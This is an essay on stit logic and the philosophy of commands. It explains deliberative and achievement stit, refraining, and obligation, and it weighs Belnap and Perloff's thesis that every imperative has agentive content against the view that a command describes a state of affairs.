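# Commands as orders to see to it that something holds

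## Choices, histories and what it takes to see to something

See-to-it-that logic, usually called stit logic, is a branch of modal logic, the part of logic that deals with expressions such as "necessarily" and "possibly". Its subject is agency, or what a person makes true by choosing one way rather than another. Philosophers use it to study obligations, promises and commands. Nuel Belnap, one of its founders, holds that anyone who gives a command is asking the addressee for an action. Judging that thesis requires a fairly exact idea of what seeing to something involves.

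Suppose that α, who has the authority to do so, orders β to see to it that the report is sent by noon. If the report is not sent by then, β has failed to carry out the order. If it is sent, it is less obvious whether β has carried out the order. β may have sent it, a colleague, γ, may have sent it while β was away, or it may have been on a timer that nobody could stop. Only in the first case is it natural to say without hesitation that β saw to it that the report was sent.

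### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic separates these cases by picturing time as a tree. The points of the tree are moments, ordered from earlier to later. The tree branches only towards the future, because more than one thing may still happen, while the past is fixed. A history is one complete branch, a whole course of events from the beginning of time to the end. Logicians call this picture "branching time", but Müller (2014) notes in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action* that Belnap rejects the label because histories branch, rather than time itself.

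At nine in the morning, many histories pass through the present moment. On some of them the report is sent by noon, and on others it isn't. So at nine o'clock, "the report is sent by noon" is true on some histories and false on others. Stit logic evaluates every sentence this way, at a moment and a history together. A sentence that is true on every history through a moment is settled at that moment, and no choice made then can change it. If β finished drafting the report yesterday, it is settled this morning that β drafted it. By noon, it is settled whether the report has been sent.

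An agent's choice is a set of histories. At each moment, the agent's choices divide up the histories through that moment, so that every history belongs to exactly one choice. Choosing rules out every history outside the chosen set, but seldom leaves only one. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the European Agent Systems Summer School, quotes an example from Belnap and his co-authors: when Jones butters the toast, he excludes the histories on which he does not butter it, but much about the future remains open.

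An agent may also have just one choice, which contains every history, so choosing rules out nothing. Belnap (1991) suggests in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and that we certainly are when asleep.

Two restrictions keep this account of choice plausible. The first is that nobody can choose between histories that have not yet split. If two histories run together until they split at eleven, β cannot choose one and exclude the other at nine.

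The other restriction, the independence of agents, matters much more for commands. Any choice open to β at a moment shares at least one history with any choice open to γ at the same moment. Every combination of simultaneous choices is therefore possible, or as Belnap puts it, "something happens". *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) gives the informal version, that no agent's action can deprive the others of choices they have.

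The independence rule covers only simultaneous choices. β's choice at nine cannot remove an option γ has at nine, but it may leave γ with no choice about the report at ten, for example by locking γ's account. The rule is still strong. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, Chellas (1992) reports that Belnap himself called it a "fierce constraint". Chellas would consider dropping it because of its effect on nested stit sentences, in which one agent sees to it that another sees to something.

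### One report, four histories

Now let β and γ both be at their desks at nine. Each chooses, at the same moment and without waiting for the other, whether to send the report. It is sent unless neither of them sends it. To keep the example small, suppose that pressing "send" always works and that nobody and nothing else can get the report out. Independence guarantees that all four combinations can occur, and one history for each is enough:

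- on h1 both send it;
- on h2 only β sends it;
- on h3 only γ sends it;
- on h4 neither does.

β's two choices are then the sets {h1, h2} (send) and {h3, h4} (do not send). γ's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Neither of them can choose a single history. By sending, β leaves it to γ whether the outcome is h1 or h2.

Here Q stands for "the report is sent by noon" and [β stit: Q] for "β sees to it that Q". Logicians have proposed several exact meanings for [β stit: Q] that differ mostly in how they treat two conditions.

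- **Positive condition.** Q holds on every history that β's choice leaves open.
- **Negative condition.** Q was not already settled when β chose. At least one history through the moment of choice lacks Q.

The positive condition requires that β's choice guarantee Q, and the negative condition that Q was not already guaranteed.

The simplest operator, Chellas stit or cstit, has the positive condition alone. In the formulation of Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, [β cstit: Q] is true at a moment m and a history h just in case Q is true at m on every history in the choice of β's that contains h. Deliberative stit, or dstit, adds the negative condition: [β dstit: Q] is true at m and h just in case [β cstit: Q] is true there and Q is false at m on some history through m. If □Q abbreviates "it is settled that Q", each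 operator can define the other:

[β dstit: Q] ↔ [β cstit: Q] ∧ ¬□Q

[β cstit: Q] ↔ [β dstit: Q] ∨ □Q

(The name "Chellas stit" is a little unfortunate. Brian Chellas's own operator looks back to a choice made one moment earlier, as EASSS's slides show, and Balbiani and colleagues point out that it came without the independence of agents.)

Applied to the report at nine o'clock, deliberative stit gives the following.

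| History | β | γ | The report is sent | [β dstit: sent] | [γ dstit: sent] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | sends | sends | true | true | true |
| h2 | sends | does not | true | true | false |
| h3 | does not | sends | true | false | true |
| h4 | does not | does not | false | false | false |

The negative condition is met on every history, because the report is not sent on h4 and so it is not settled at nine that it will be sent. The positive condition is met on h1 and h2, because β's choice to send leaves only those two histories open and the report is sent on both. It fails on h3, because β's choice there also leaves h4 open, and the report is not sent on h4.

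On h3, the third row of the table, the report is sent by noon, as α wanted, but β did nothing to send it and so did not see to it that it was sent. Accounts of commands disagree about whether β has nevertheless carried out the order, and the table is not enough to settle this. It does show that "the report is sent" and "β sees to it that the report is sent" are different things to ask for, since the first holds on three histories and the second on two.

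On h1, β and γ each see to it that the report is sent, although neither was needed. If β had stayed idle while γ pressed the button, the report would still have gone out. Both agents count as seeing to it because the negative condition is weaker than the familiar test of whether the result would have failed without the agent's action. The condition requires only some history on which the report stays unsent, and h4 is one.

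An agent who can guarantee an outcome may be unable to prevent it. β can guarantee that the report is sent, but not that it isn't, because γ may send it anyway. On h4 the report is not sent, but neither β nor γ alone has seen to that. They have seen to it together, because a group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices, and the overlap of β's not sending and γ's not sending contains only h4.

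This all assumes that pressing "send" delivers the report. If the mail server might fail afterwards, β's choice leaves open a history on which the report never arrives, and β sees to something weaker, perhaps only that the report is in the outbox.

### Looking back from noon

Whether one uses cstit or dstit makes no difference to the table at nine o'clock, but it makes a large difference at noon. By noon on h3, γ has sent the report, and no choice can now undo that. Since "the report has been sent" holds on every history through this moment, it holds on every history that any choice of β's leaves open. So on Chellas stit β now sees to it that the report has been sent, and so does every other agent, including those who have never heard of the report. Deliberative stit avoids this because its negative condition fails when the matter is settled. But deliberative stit evaluates a choice only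 at the moment of choosing, so the negative condition also fails at noon on h2, and it is false there that β sees to it that the report has been sent, even though β sent it.

At noon, the natural question is whether it is β's doing that the report has been sent. Questions of this form can be answered using achievement stit, or astit, the operator that Belnap developed with Michael Perloff. Its definition also requires instants, which group moments on different histories that share a clock time. Noon on h1, h2, h3 and h4, for example, gives four moments at one instant. Then [β astit: Q] is true at a moment m if β had a choice at some earlier moment w that meets two conditions.

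- **Positive condition.** Take every history that β's actual choice at w left open. Q holds on all of them at the instant of m.
- **Negative condition.** On at least one history through w, Q fails at that same instant.

Belnap calls w the "witness" and the moment at which Q fails the "counter". At noon on h2, the witness is nine o'clock, because β chose to send then and the report has gone by noon on both histories which that choice left open. The counter is noon on h4. On h3 there is no witness, because β's choice at nine left h4 open and β had no more choices after that. So in this example achievement stit gives the same results at noon as deliberative stit gave at nine, which is a reason to use the simpler deliberative operator whenever only one choice is involved.

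Seeing to something often takes more than one choice. Belnap gives the example of a runner who keeps up a steady pace and finishes the mile in exactly ten minutes. The runner could have dropped out at frequent moments along the way, and there was no last such moment. No single choice guaranteed the finish, because each left it possible to give up later, but the runner surely saw to it. Belnap therefore lets a whole chain of choices serve as the witness, meaning what guarantees the outcome.

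Belnap also acknowledges that these conditions leave out the agent's intentions. If β accidentally sends the report by leaning on the keyboard, and leaning on the keyboard was one of β's choices in the sense defined, then β has seen to it that the report is sent. He offers the analysis as an approximation, useful insofar as it helps when we are confused.

More fundamentally, Chellas does not think that the negative condition belongs to the meaning of "sees to it that" at all. He allows that we may sometimes use the phrase to suggest that someone really saw to it, but such a suggestion need not be part of the truth conditions. He objects that, with the condition, an agent can see to something without seeing to what follows from it. Belnap regards this as a virtue. In his example, someone who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not thereby see to it that the man is injured, even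 though the first entails the second. Chellas replies that Belnap has misread the English sentence. On Chellas's reading, it means that there is an injured man and that the agent sees to it that *he* is bandaged, and nothing follows from that about who saw to the injury.

I find the reply fair as far as the bandage goes.

It does not cover the case at noon on h3. The sentence "β sees to it that the report has been sent" is unambiguous, and without the negative condition it is true of a β who did nothing. Chellas himself finds it hard to believe that agents are responsible for whatever is settled. He would like a logic that avoids this result but in which agents who see to something also see to its consequences. He leaves open how to interpret such a logic, and admits that he has no strong arguments for the principle about consequences beyond the fact that it sounds right. Part of that principle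 holds in any case, since whoever sees to it that A and B both hold sees to at least one of them.

### Refraining

On h3 and h4 β does not see to it that the report is sent. That description fits β, and it fits equally a stranger on another continent who has no access to the report. The difference is that β could have sent it and chose otherwise. Stit logic expresses this by putting one stit sentence inside another. β refrains from seeing to it that Q when β sees to it that β does not see to it that Q:

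[β stit: ¬[β stit: Q]]

Refraining is easily confused with two other things. One is merely not seeing to it, ¬[β stit: Q], which is true of the stranger. The other is seeing to the opposite, [β stit: ¬Q], which would require β to guarantee that the report is not sent. Belnap distinguishes all three in a single diagram with one agent and two moments of choice, using achievement stit as the operator. The diagram contains only points and letters, but a story about a report fits it.

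At eight o'clock β can delete the only copy of the report or keep it. If β keeps it, chance decides whether β's network connection comes up. If it does, at nine β can send the report or leave it in the outbox, where a timer may or may not send it. If the connection stays down, β has no further choice. By noon one of five things has happened.

1. β deleted the report. β has seen to it that it is not sent, with eight o'clock as the witness.
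2. β kept the report and sent it at nine. β has seen to it that it is sent. The witness is nine o'clock and not eight, because merely keeping the copy left it open that the report would never go.
3. β left it in the outbox and the timer worked. The report has gone, by luck. β did not see to that, and β refrained from seeing to it.
4. β left it in the outbox and the timer failed. The report has not gone. β refrained here too, but did not see to it that the report stayed unsent, since the timer might have worked.
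5. The connection stayed down. β did not see to it that the report was sent, whether or not someone else got it out by other means. Nor did β refrain. β's one choice was to keep the copy, and that choice left open the second outcome, in which β does send the report. So β never guaranteed β's own inaction.

The third and fourth outcomes show refraining without seeing to the opposite, and the fifth shows not seeing to it without refraining. (In the first outcome β sees to the opposite and refrains as well, because sending the report was still a possibility at eight.)

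For deliberative stit, the definition implies that an agent refrains from seeing to it that Q exactly when the agent does not see to it that Q but had, at that same moment, a choice that would have done so. In the four-history example, β therefore refrains on h3 and h4, and γ refrains on h2 and h4. On h3, the report arrives on time even though β refrains.

The same test shows that refraining from refraining from seeing to something amounts to seeing to it. With achievement stit, Belnap gets this result only if the agent does not make infinitely many real choices in a bounded period of time. The ten-minute runner violates this condition, because the runner could have stopped at any of an infinite series of moments.

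### The best histories

Commands are often said to create obligations, and the simplest way to add obligation to this picture is to grade the histories. *Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, does this by picking out a non-empty set of ideal histories through a moment, those that conform to the standards in force. The ideal-history ought, written O, is then defined so that OQ is true at a moment when Q holds on all the ideal histories through it. Suppose that the standards require the report to be sent, no matter who sends it, and that the ideal histories are h1, h2 and h3. It ought to be that the report is sent, since it is sent on all three. It is not the case that it ought to be that β sees to it, because β does nothing on h3. Ranking h3 below h1 and h2 would reverse the second verdict. The ranking applies to whole courses of events, including the parts that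 depend on γ or on chance, whereas the dominance ought of *Agency and obligation* (1996) starts from a comparison of the agent's own choices.

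## The view that every command asks for an action

A standard that only requires the report to go out is met both in h2, where β sends it, and in h3, where γ does. An order seems different, because when α tells β to send the report, α asks β in particular to do something, and γ's sending it looks at best like a lucky substitute. Belnap and Perloff generalize this observation into a thesis about every imperative, including ones like "Be quiet" that do not mention an action.

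The thesis is about an imperative's content, not its force, which is what the speaker does with the sentence on a given occasion. "Send the report" has the same content whether it is an order from a manager or advice from a friend. In *Dynamic Models in Imperative Logic*, Žarnić (2011) quotes the thesis from Belnap, Perloff and Xu's book *Facing the future* (2001): whatever the force, "the content of every imperative is agentive".

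A sentence is agentive in β when it reports something β does. "β presses 'send'" is agentive in β, whereas "the report is sent" is not agentive in anyone.

### Five theses

Belnap and Perloff first argued for this view in a paper of 1988, *Seeing to it that*. Belnap restated their claims three years later, in this order:

1. The stit complement thesis: "β sees to it that Q" is grammatical and meaningful for any sentence Q, though it may be silly.
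2. The agentiveness of stit thesis: "β sees to it that Q" is always agentive in β, whatever Q is.
3. The stit paraphrase thesis: Q is agentive in β just in case "β sees to it that Q" is a paraphrase of Q.
4. The restricted complement thesis: an imperative must take an agentive as its complement. So must statements of obligation, permission and ability, along with requests, promises, intentions and much else.
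5. The stit normal form thesis: in studying all these constructions, "nothing except confusion is lost" if we take their complements to be all and only stit sentences.

The complement thesis allows both "Ophelia saw to it that she got herself to a nunnery" and "Ophelia saw to it that she had flowers in her hair", although only the first complement describes something one does.

The paraphrase thesis gives a test for agency. "β sees to it that Q" always implies Q, because nobody can see to something false, so the test is whether Q could be true without β seeing to it. EASSS's slides apply the test to Queequeg, the harpooner in *Moby Dick*. On a careful reading, "Queequeg struck home with his harpoon" is agentive and "Queequeg's harpoon struck home" is not, since the harpoon might have slipped. Putting "Queequeg sees to it that" in front of either sentence produces an agentive one, but it changes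 the meaning of the second sentence and not the first.

The four histories give the same result without relying on how the sentences sound in English. "β presses 'send'" is true on h1 and h2, exactly the histories on which β sees to it that β presses "send". "The report is sent" fails the test because it is also true on h3, where β does not see to it that the report is sent.

The normal form thesis now follows quickly. Suppose that α gives β an order with the content Q. By the restricted complement thesis, Q is agentive. If β is the agent, the paraphrase thesis gives

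Q ↔ [β stit: Q]

and we can put the right-hand side in place of Q without changing what α ordered. The agentiveness thesis guarantees that the new complement is also agentive, and so of the permitted kind. Since Q was the content of an arbitrary order, every order has a stit sentence as its content, or something equivalent to one.

The derivation assumes that a command's complement must report the addressee's agency, and it needs this assumption to get from Q to [β stit: Q]. The addressee is the natural candidate for commands, but Belnap words the restricted complement thesis so that an imperative needs an agentive complement, without specifying whose agency it must report.

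The view depends mostly on the restricted complement thesis. Someone who thinks that α can order simply that the report be sent may accept the paraphrase test, agree that "the report is sent" fails it, and conclude that some orders have non-agentive contents. To answer this objection, Belnap and Perloff need a reason for the restriction.

### What can follow "Mary demanded that"

Belnap finds the reason in the larger sentences that contain sentences about action. He argues mainly against Donald Davidson, whose work from 1967 onwards made it standard to treat actions as events. Davidson takes "Jones buttered the toast" to mean that there was an event of Jones buttering the toast. This explains why "Jones buttered the toast at midnight" implies that he buttered it.

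Davidson set out to explain simple action sentences and what they imply. Belnap objects that a theory of meaning should also explain how "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast" and "Jones, butter the toast!" get their meanings from the sentence about Jones that each contains. He claims that in these larger settings it matters that the inner sentence is agentive and who the agent is.

The example of the report shows why it matters who the agent is. Suppose α tells β to send the report and tells γ not to, perhaps because the client expects a message from β. These orders are sensible, and on h2 both addressees do as α asked. But if we leave out the agents, α has ordered that the report be sent and that it not be sent, which is a contradiction. The contents of the orders therefore have to include β's sending the report and γ's not sending it.

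A theory of events can express the order to β, since "There is a sending of the report by β" mentions β and can follow "α demanded that". It has more trouble with the order to γ to refrain. "There is no sending of the report by γ" is true if γ considers sending it and holds back, but also if γ is asleep. Refraining is something γ does, so the absence of an event isn't enough. As Belnap puts it, propositions and sentences have negations, but actions and events do not. Stit sentences have negations, so stit can express γ's refraining.

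Belnap also finds support in Davidson's own text. At the end of the 1967 paper, Davidson proposes to handle intention with the phrase "it was intentional of x that p", where x names the agent and p is a sentence saying that the agent did something. The phrase takes a sentence as its input, and the agent must be recoverable from that sentence, but as far as Belnap can tell the proposal makes no other use of the idea that actions are events.

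These arguments don't rule out a theory of events that supplies the right complement, and Belnap says only that "perhaps" such a theory lacks the resources. A follower of Davidson could add an account of refraining and a rule that an order must describe an event whose agent is the addressee. These additions would amount to nearly the same thing as the restricted complement thesis.

A more serious limit of the example of β and γ is that it shows only that some orders have agentive contents, while Belnap and Perloff claim that all of them do. The stronger claim gets some support from the fact that orders share their complements with the other constructions on Belnap's list. If β is told to send the report, β may answer "I will", "I promise to" or "I can't", and in each case the missing words are "send the report", with β as the agent. It would be odd if the order had one kind of content and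 the promise that accepts it had another. But β could equally well answer "Consider it done", which leaves open who will send the report.

### From Anselm to Kanger

The operator is much older than the thesis. Belnap traces it to Anselm of Canterbury, who analysed the Latin verb *facere*, "to do", around 1100. Anselm held that whoever does anything either makes something the case (*facere esse*) or makes something not the case (*facere non esse*). To analyse doing is therefore to analyse making it the case that p, where p describes a state of affairs. EASSS's slides give an example from Anselm's life: the King is responsible for Anselm's exile just in case the King sees to it that Anselm is in exile. Anselm also arranged such statements in a kind of square of opposition, the traditional diagram of which statements contradict or exclude one another. According to Belnap, nobody seems to have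 noticed this work until modal logic revived in the twentieth century.

The modern versions grew out of law and obligation. In 1919 the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld wrote of a right that X has against Y "that he shall stay off the former's land". What Y owes X is an action of Y's, though Hohfeld never detached the action from the right. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger came closer in 1957 with the formula

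Ought(Y sees to it that F(X, Y))

where F(X, Y) is some condition involving the two people. Kanger used "sees to it that" without comment, and only behind an "ought". Alan Ross Anderson gave agency a formula of its own in 1962, and Chellas supplied an explicit semantics in 1969, in a book about imperatives. Several philosophers tried modal approaches of their own, among them von Wright, Chisholm, Kenny and Castañeda, and *Stit and the language of agency* (1991) compares stit with their proposals and with Davidson's refusal to go that way at all. Belnap dates the start of his own research to discussions with colleagues of Charles Hamblin's book *Imperatives*, which appeared in 1987.

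Hohfeld, Kanger and Chellas all needed to express agency because they were supplying the complement of a duty or an imperative. That makes the restricted complement thesis look natural, but it is weak evidence for the thesis. A lawyer has good reason to record who bears a duty, but it does not follow that every duty or order must specify who bears it. Although Chellas had an operator for agency, he did not require every imperative to contain it.

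### The order and its content

Perloff applied the operator directly to imperatives in "Stit and the Imperative" (1995). Karpov, in *What Ought to Be Done for Imperative Logic* (2019), says Perloff was the first to suggest that "α sees to it that Q" is a natural form for the action in a command. Perloff also proved that seeing to it that Q does not imply seeing to it that Q or R, which matters for orders that offer alternatives. A chapter of *Facing the future*, also titled "Stit and the Imperative", discusses negated imperatives and imperatives inside larger sentences.

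In this proposal, the sentence "β sees to it that the report is sent" has to be what α orders, and α's act of ordering has to be something further. If the sentence were itself the order, nobody could disobey, because the sentence is true only if β has acted. Karpov (2015), in *Императивы в stit-подходе* ("Imperatives in the stit approach"), makes this point about a bare achievement-stit formula, which allows for an obeyed order or no order at all, but not for a disobeyed one.

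In the later paper Karpov represents that act by its effect on β's obligations:

[α astit: O[β dstit: Q]]

This formula means "α has seen to it that β ought to see to it that Q", where O is the ideal-history ought. It is compatible with β's refraining, and Karpov proves that whenever it is true, β is able to refrain. On the ideal histories β sees to it that Q, which by the negative condition requires some history through the same moment on which Q fails. β refrains on that history.

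A sergeant who orders a soldier to remain subject to gravity has therefore imposed no obligation of this form. That seems right, and it supports the view that commands have agentive content. If the content were just the state of affairs, the sergeant would have given an order that nobody could fail to carry out.

### Orders that mention no action

"β is home by six" fails the paraphrase test because it would be true even if a friend had carried β home asleep, so it cannot be the content of "Be home by six". Belnap insists that the restriction applies even when a complement does not look agentive, and in normal form the command becomes "α orders β to see to it that β is home by six". Likewise, "Be quiet" is an order to β to see to it that β is quiet. A person who could talk but keeps silent complies with this order, although keeping silent involves no visible action.

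English marks imperatives partly by leaving out the subject, as Kaufmann (2019) notes in *Imperatives*. "Be quiet" doesn't name an agent, and it also has no verb for what the agent should do, so the hearer has to supply both. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, takes the content of an imperative to be a property indexed to its addressee, with a modal element that concerns the future. This agrees with Belnap and Perloff that the command concerns the addressee's situation. It doesn't yet show that the addressee has to act, since someone can have the property of being home by six without having done anything to get there.

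Better evidence for this view comes from orders that seem to ask for something outside anyone's control. When a dance teacher calls out "Be taller!", the order makes sense to the pupils, and they straighten their backs. They look for something they can do and take the teacher to be asking for that. If an order could simply specify a state of affairs, the pupils would have less reason to reinterpret this one.

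"Get well soon" seems to count against the claim that every imperative, whatever its force, asks for an action. It has the form of an imperative, but people say it without asking anyone to do anything. A defender can borrow a distinction from Žarnić, who observes that "Let it be the case that the door is shut" is closer to a wish than to an imperative, while "See to it that the door is shut" has a plainly agentive content. "Get well soon" would then be a wish in the form of an imperative. This defence is a little too convenient, because it saves the generalisation by excluding the awkward cases. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to commands. If a commanding officer ordered a soldier to get well soon, the soldier would probably take it as an instruction to rest.

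### Orders not to do something

The obvious content for "Don't send the report" is ¬[β stit: the report is sent]. The restricted complement thesis excludes it, because merely not seeing to something, like the stranger with no access to the report, is not agentive. The order must ask β to refrain:

[β stit: ¬[β stit: the report is sent]]

"Don't let the report go out" requires more than "Don't send it": it requires [β stit: the report is not sent]. When β and γ are both at their desks, β can obey "Don't send it" alone but needs γ's cooperation to obey "Don't let it go out." English speakers notice this difference, and the position of the negation explains it.

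However, an agent can refrain from doing something only if they have an opportunity to do it, and complying with a prohibition often seems not to require one. In one outcome of the earlier story with the timer, β's network connection stayed down, so β neither sent the report nor refrained from sending it. If α had said "Don't send the report", then on this analysis β would have neither disobeyed the order nor carried it out. Yet most managers would accept that β complied.

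Suppose a company forbids its staff to open a certain safe. A clerk who never learns where the safe is, and never has the chance to open it, has surely not broken the rule. Belnap and Perloff could reply that obeying a rule, unlike merely not breaking it, requires a choice. That distinction is reasonable, but on their view the prohibition then demands more than the company is likely to check.

### Whether the paraphrase changes the order

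If an order already contains a verb of action, the paraphrase doesn't change what is ordered, provided that it keeps the verb. "Jones, see to it that you butter the toast" may sound sterner than "Jones, butter the toast", but it orders the same thing. "Jones, see to it that the toast is buttered" is a different order, since it seems to let Jones have someone else butter the toast. The paraphrase thesis allows only the version that puts the whole original sentence after "see to it that".

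Repeating the operator does no damage either. With deliberative stit,

[β dstit: [β dstit: Q]] ↔ [β dstit: Q]

If β's choice guarantees Q, then β sees to it that Q on every history in that choice. β does not see to it that Q on the history where Q fails, so it was not already settled that β would see to it that Q. These are the two conditions for β to see to it that β sees to it that Q. Conversely, if β sees to it that β sees to it that Q, then β sees to it that Q, because nobody can see to something false.

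The paraphrase affects which orders follow from which. Deontic logicians, who study obligation and permission, have long asked whether obligations to do two things imply an obligation to do both. Belnap calls the question ill-formed until we know how conjunction behaves inside stit. Karpov finds that two orders imply a single order for both results, but that an order for both results does not imply an order for each. Alf Ross and Daniel Vanderveken, earlier writers on the logic of imperatives, had held that it does.

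A case where part of the outcome is already settled helps explain Karpov's counterintuitive result. Suppose α tells β to see to it that the report is sent with the March figures in it, but β already put the figures in yesterday. β can still see to it that the report goes out with those figures, but can no longer see to it that the figures are in the report. β could not carry out a separate order to do that, and α did not give one.

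"Be home by six" fits this view less well. Suppose a parent says this to β at noon, before β goes out, and a snowstorm then blocks the door until the next morning. β is at home at six, but had no choice about it once the snow came, and nothing β chose earlier guaranteed it. According to the normal form, β has not done what the parent ordered. Yet it would be strange to tell β so, and stranger still to hold it against β. The parent got everything they asked for if they wanted β safe indoors, but not if they were teaching β to keep to a curfew, since the storm gave β no chance to practise.

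## The view that a command describes a state of affairs

On one simple theory, the content of "Be home by six" is that β is home by six, and addressing the order to β makes β answerable if β is not. β will usually have to do something to be home by six, but on this theory that is a fact about β's situation, not part of the order. The order was therefore fulfilled when the snow kept β at home, and a parent who only wanted β safe indoors got what they asked for.

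In this theory, the content of a command can describe an action but doesn't have to. When α tells β to send the report and tells γ not to, the contents can be "β sends the report" and "γ does not send the report", so the theory is compatible with Belnap's point that the agents matter in such orders.

This view also explains prohibitions better. The clerk who never finds the forbidden safe complies with the company's rule, because the rule's content is only that the clerk does not open the safe. A stranger who doesn't open it isn't complying, because the company gave the stranger no order.

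### An imperative operator that takes any sentence

Chellas gave this view a formal setting in *The Logical Form of Imperatives* (1969). The book has one operator for "sees to it that" and another for imperatives. As Belnap observes, Chellas uses the first only inside the second, but he lets the second apply to any sentence at all. With !Q for an imperative whose content is Q, and Δβ for "β sees to it that", there are two possible orders about the report:

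!(the report is sent)

!Δβ(the report is sent)

A manager who doesn't care who sends the report can order that it be sent, and one who wants β to send it can order that β send it. The restricted complement thesis, that an imperative's content must be agentive, rules out the first order. This counts against the thesis, since many managers don't care who sends the report.

Δβ Q is true in a history at a given time if and only if Q is true at that time in every "instigative alternative" to that history for the agent β. These alternatives are the histories "under the control of or responsive to the actions of" β at that time. Every history is an alternative to itself, and alternatives must share their whole past up to, but not including, that time. Belnap objects that Chellas never explains what it is for a history to be under someone's control. If it means that the history belongs to the choice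 β actually makes, the truth condition for Δβ is close to the positive condition of the later stit operators.

As with Chellas stit, there is no negative condition, so every agent sees to whatever is already settled. An agent's instigative alternatives all share the actual history's past, so whatever is true in every history with that past is true in each of them. If Joan took out the trash yesterday, then John and everyone else see to it today that she took it out yesterday.

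Chellas later rejected the general result but still saw some merit in its application to the past. He thought that a sentence like the one about John and Joan sounds false to most people unless it just means that Joan took out the trash. The 1969 theory makes that sentence equivalent to "Joan took out the trash."

This result undermines the second order about the report, which requires β to see to it that the report is sent. That order was supposed to be stricter than one requiring only that the report be sent, but once the sending is settled, β satisfies it by doing nothing. The problem comes from the account of agency, which the imperative operator does not depend on. Someone who likes Chellas's treatment of imperatives could keep it and replace Δβ with deliberative stit.

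### Being such that Q

If the content of an order is only that the report is sent, something else has to connect that content with β. McNamara (2004), in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, describes a suitable connection. He writes about obligation rather than commands, but orders given with authority usually create obligations, and the restricted complement thesis covers both.

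McNamara's basic notion is an obligation to *be such that* something is the case. "I'm obligated to be here" means I am obligated to be such that I am here. The obligation is personal, because I am potentially responsible if I am not here, but it is not an obligation to act, because I need not be the one who gets me here. An obligation to act is the special case in which I am obligated to be such that I bring something about. Being such that the report is sent is also a property β can have, and Roberts takes the content of an imperative to be a property of this general kind.

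Belnap suspects that there is no impersonal "ought-to-be". Even if he is right, that doesn't rule out McNamara's obligations, since each of them belongs to somebody.

In the simplest version of the theory, PR Q means that Q is predetermined for β: it holds in every situation consistent with β's present abilities and disabilities. The letter d stands for "all the demands on β are met", and BA Q for "β brings it about that Q". The two kinds of obligation are then

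OB Q = PR(d → Q)

AO Q = PR(d → BA Q)

OB Q is the obligation to be such that Q, and AO Q is the obligation to bring Q about. AO Q implies OB Q, because whatever someone brings about is the case. The converse does not hold, so β can be obligated to be such that the report is sent without being obligated to send it.

β is obligated to act when Q can come about only through β, that is, when PR(Q → BA Q). With PR(d → Q), this gives PR(d → BA Q). While γ is at the next desk, β's obligation allows γ to send the report instead. Once γ has gone home and nobody else can send it, β is obligated to send it, although α has said nothing new.

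This is the best argument for the state-of-affairs view, because it explains why commands seem to require actions. Usually, what α orders will not happen unless the addressee does it. Since BA Q implies Q, McNamara's condition amounts to PR(Q ↔ BA Q), which is Belnap and Perloff's paraphrase test applied to β's present circumstances. Where the condition holds, ordering that Q is equivalent to ordering β to see to it that Q. The state-of-affairs view therefore differs from Belnap and Perloff's only over orders whose content could come about without β seeing to it.

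McNamara argues that some obligations are obligations to be a certain way, not to bring something about. If people were only ever obligated to bring things about themselves, nobody else could fulfil their obligations, yet other people sometimes do. For example, if a parent is obligated to be such that their child does her homework, and she does it without prompting, she has fulfilled the parent's obligation. McNamara doesn't claim that this argument is conclusive, since one could keep all obligations agential and give a more complicated account of fulfilment. On such an account, the parent might only have to act if the homework won't otherwise get done. He replies that this is again an obligation to be a certain way.

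In another of his examples, which involves no helper, someone may be obligated to be a cooperative person and already be one, as a deep and stable part of their character. They can't be obligated to become cooperative, and they don't need to make any effort to stay that way. The example is less convincing for commands. "Be cooperative", said before a meeting, sounds like an order to behave cooperatively in the meeting, which even a cooperative person might fail to do.

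The theory has a weakness similar to the one in Chellas's. If Q is predetermined, then PR(d → Q) holds whatever the demands on β are, so β is obligated to be such that Q. The soldier whose sergeant orders him to remain subject to gravity has that obligation after all. McNamara calls the principle contentious. He considers the defence that obligations concerning logical truths are trivial by-products of real obligations, but notes that the principle also gives obligations to people who may have no real ones, such as a castaway with no hope of rescue. His weaker systems avoid this, but in those where obligations extend to their inevitable consequences, anyone with at least one obligation is also obligated to be such that everything predetermined holds. That is odd, but easier to accept than Chellas's original result, because it doesn't imply that anyone has done anything.

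### Locked in at noon

At ten in the morning β is at home, and α orders β to be there at noon. At eleven γ locks the only door from the outside, and it stays locked until one. At noon β is at home. Does that satisfy the order?

On the state-of-affairs view, a command is fulfilled if the state it describes holds, even if the person commanded did nothing to bring it about. McNamara gives a similar verdict on a case where someone is obligated to be in Boston tomorrow and kidnappers take them there. Being in Boston fulfils the obligation, although the person did nothing to get there.

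Belnap doesn't discuss the case, but his definition of achievement stit implies that β has not seen to being at home at noon. β's choice at ten to stay in didn't guarantee it, since the door might have remained unlocked and β might have gone out at half past eleven. After eleven β could no longer see to it, because it was already settled that β would be at home at noon. If γ had left the door unlocked and β had stayed in, β's choices up to noon would together have guaranteed it, as the runner's choices together guarantee the ten-minute mile.

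In one version of the case, β reads all morning, intends to be at home at noon as ordered, and never discovers that the door is locked. In another, β decides at half past eleven to go out, finds the door locked and spends the next half hour trying to break it down. Most people would say that β did as α asked in the first version, but would hesitate to say so in the second. The state-of-affairs view counts the order as satisfied in both versions, and the stit view in neither.

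Defenders of the first view can explain the difference by distinguishing between satisfying an order and obeying it. The order is satisfied when β is at home at noon. Obeying it also depends on how β responded, and the β who attacked the door did not obey. This is one way the addressee's role can add agency without changing the order's content.

A stit theorist may answer that a theory of commands should explain obedience, and that the bare content "β is at home" cannot explain α's complaint against the β at the door. That is true, but agentive content can't explain the complaint either. On the stit view, the reader has also failed to do what α ordered, yet α has no complaint against the reader. The β at the door and the reader differ in what they were trying to do, which Belnap's conditions leave out.

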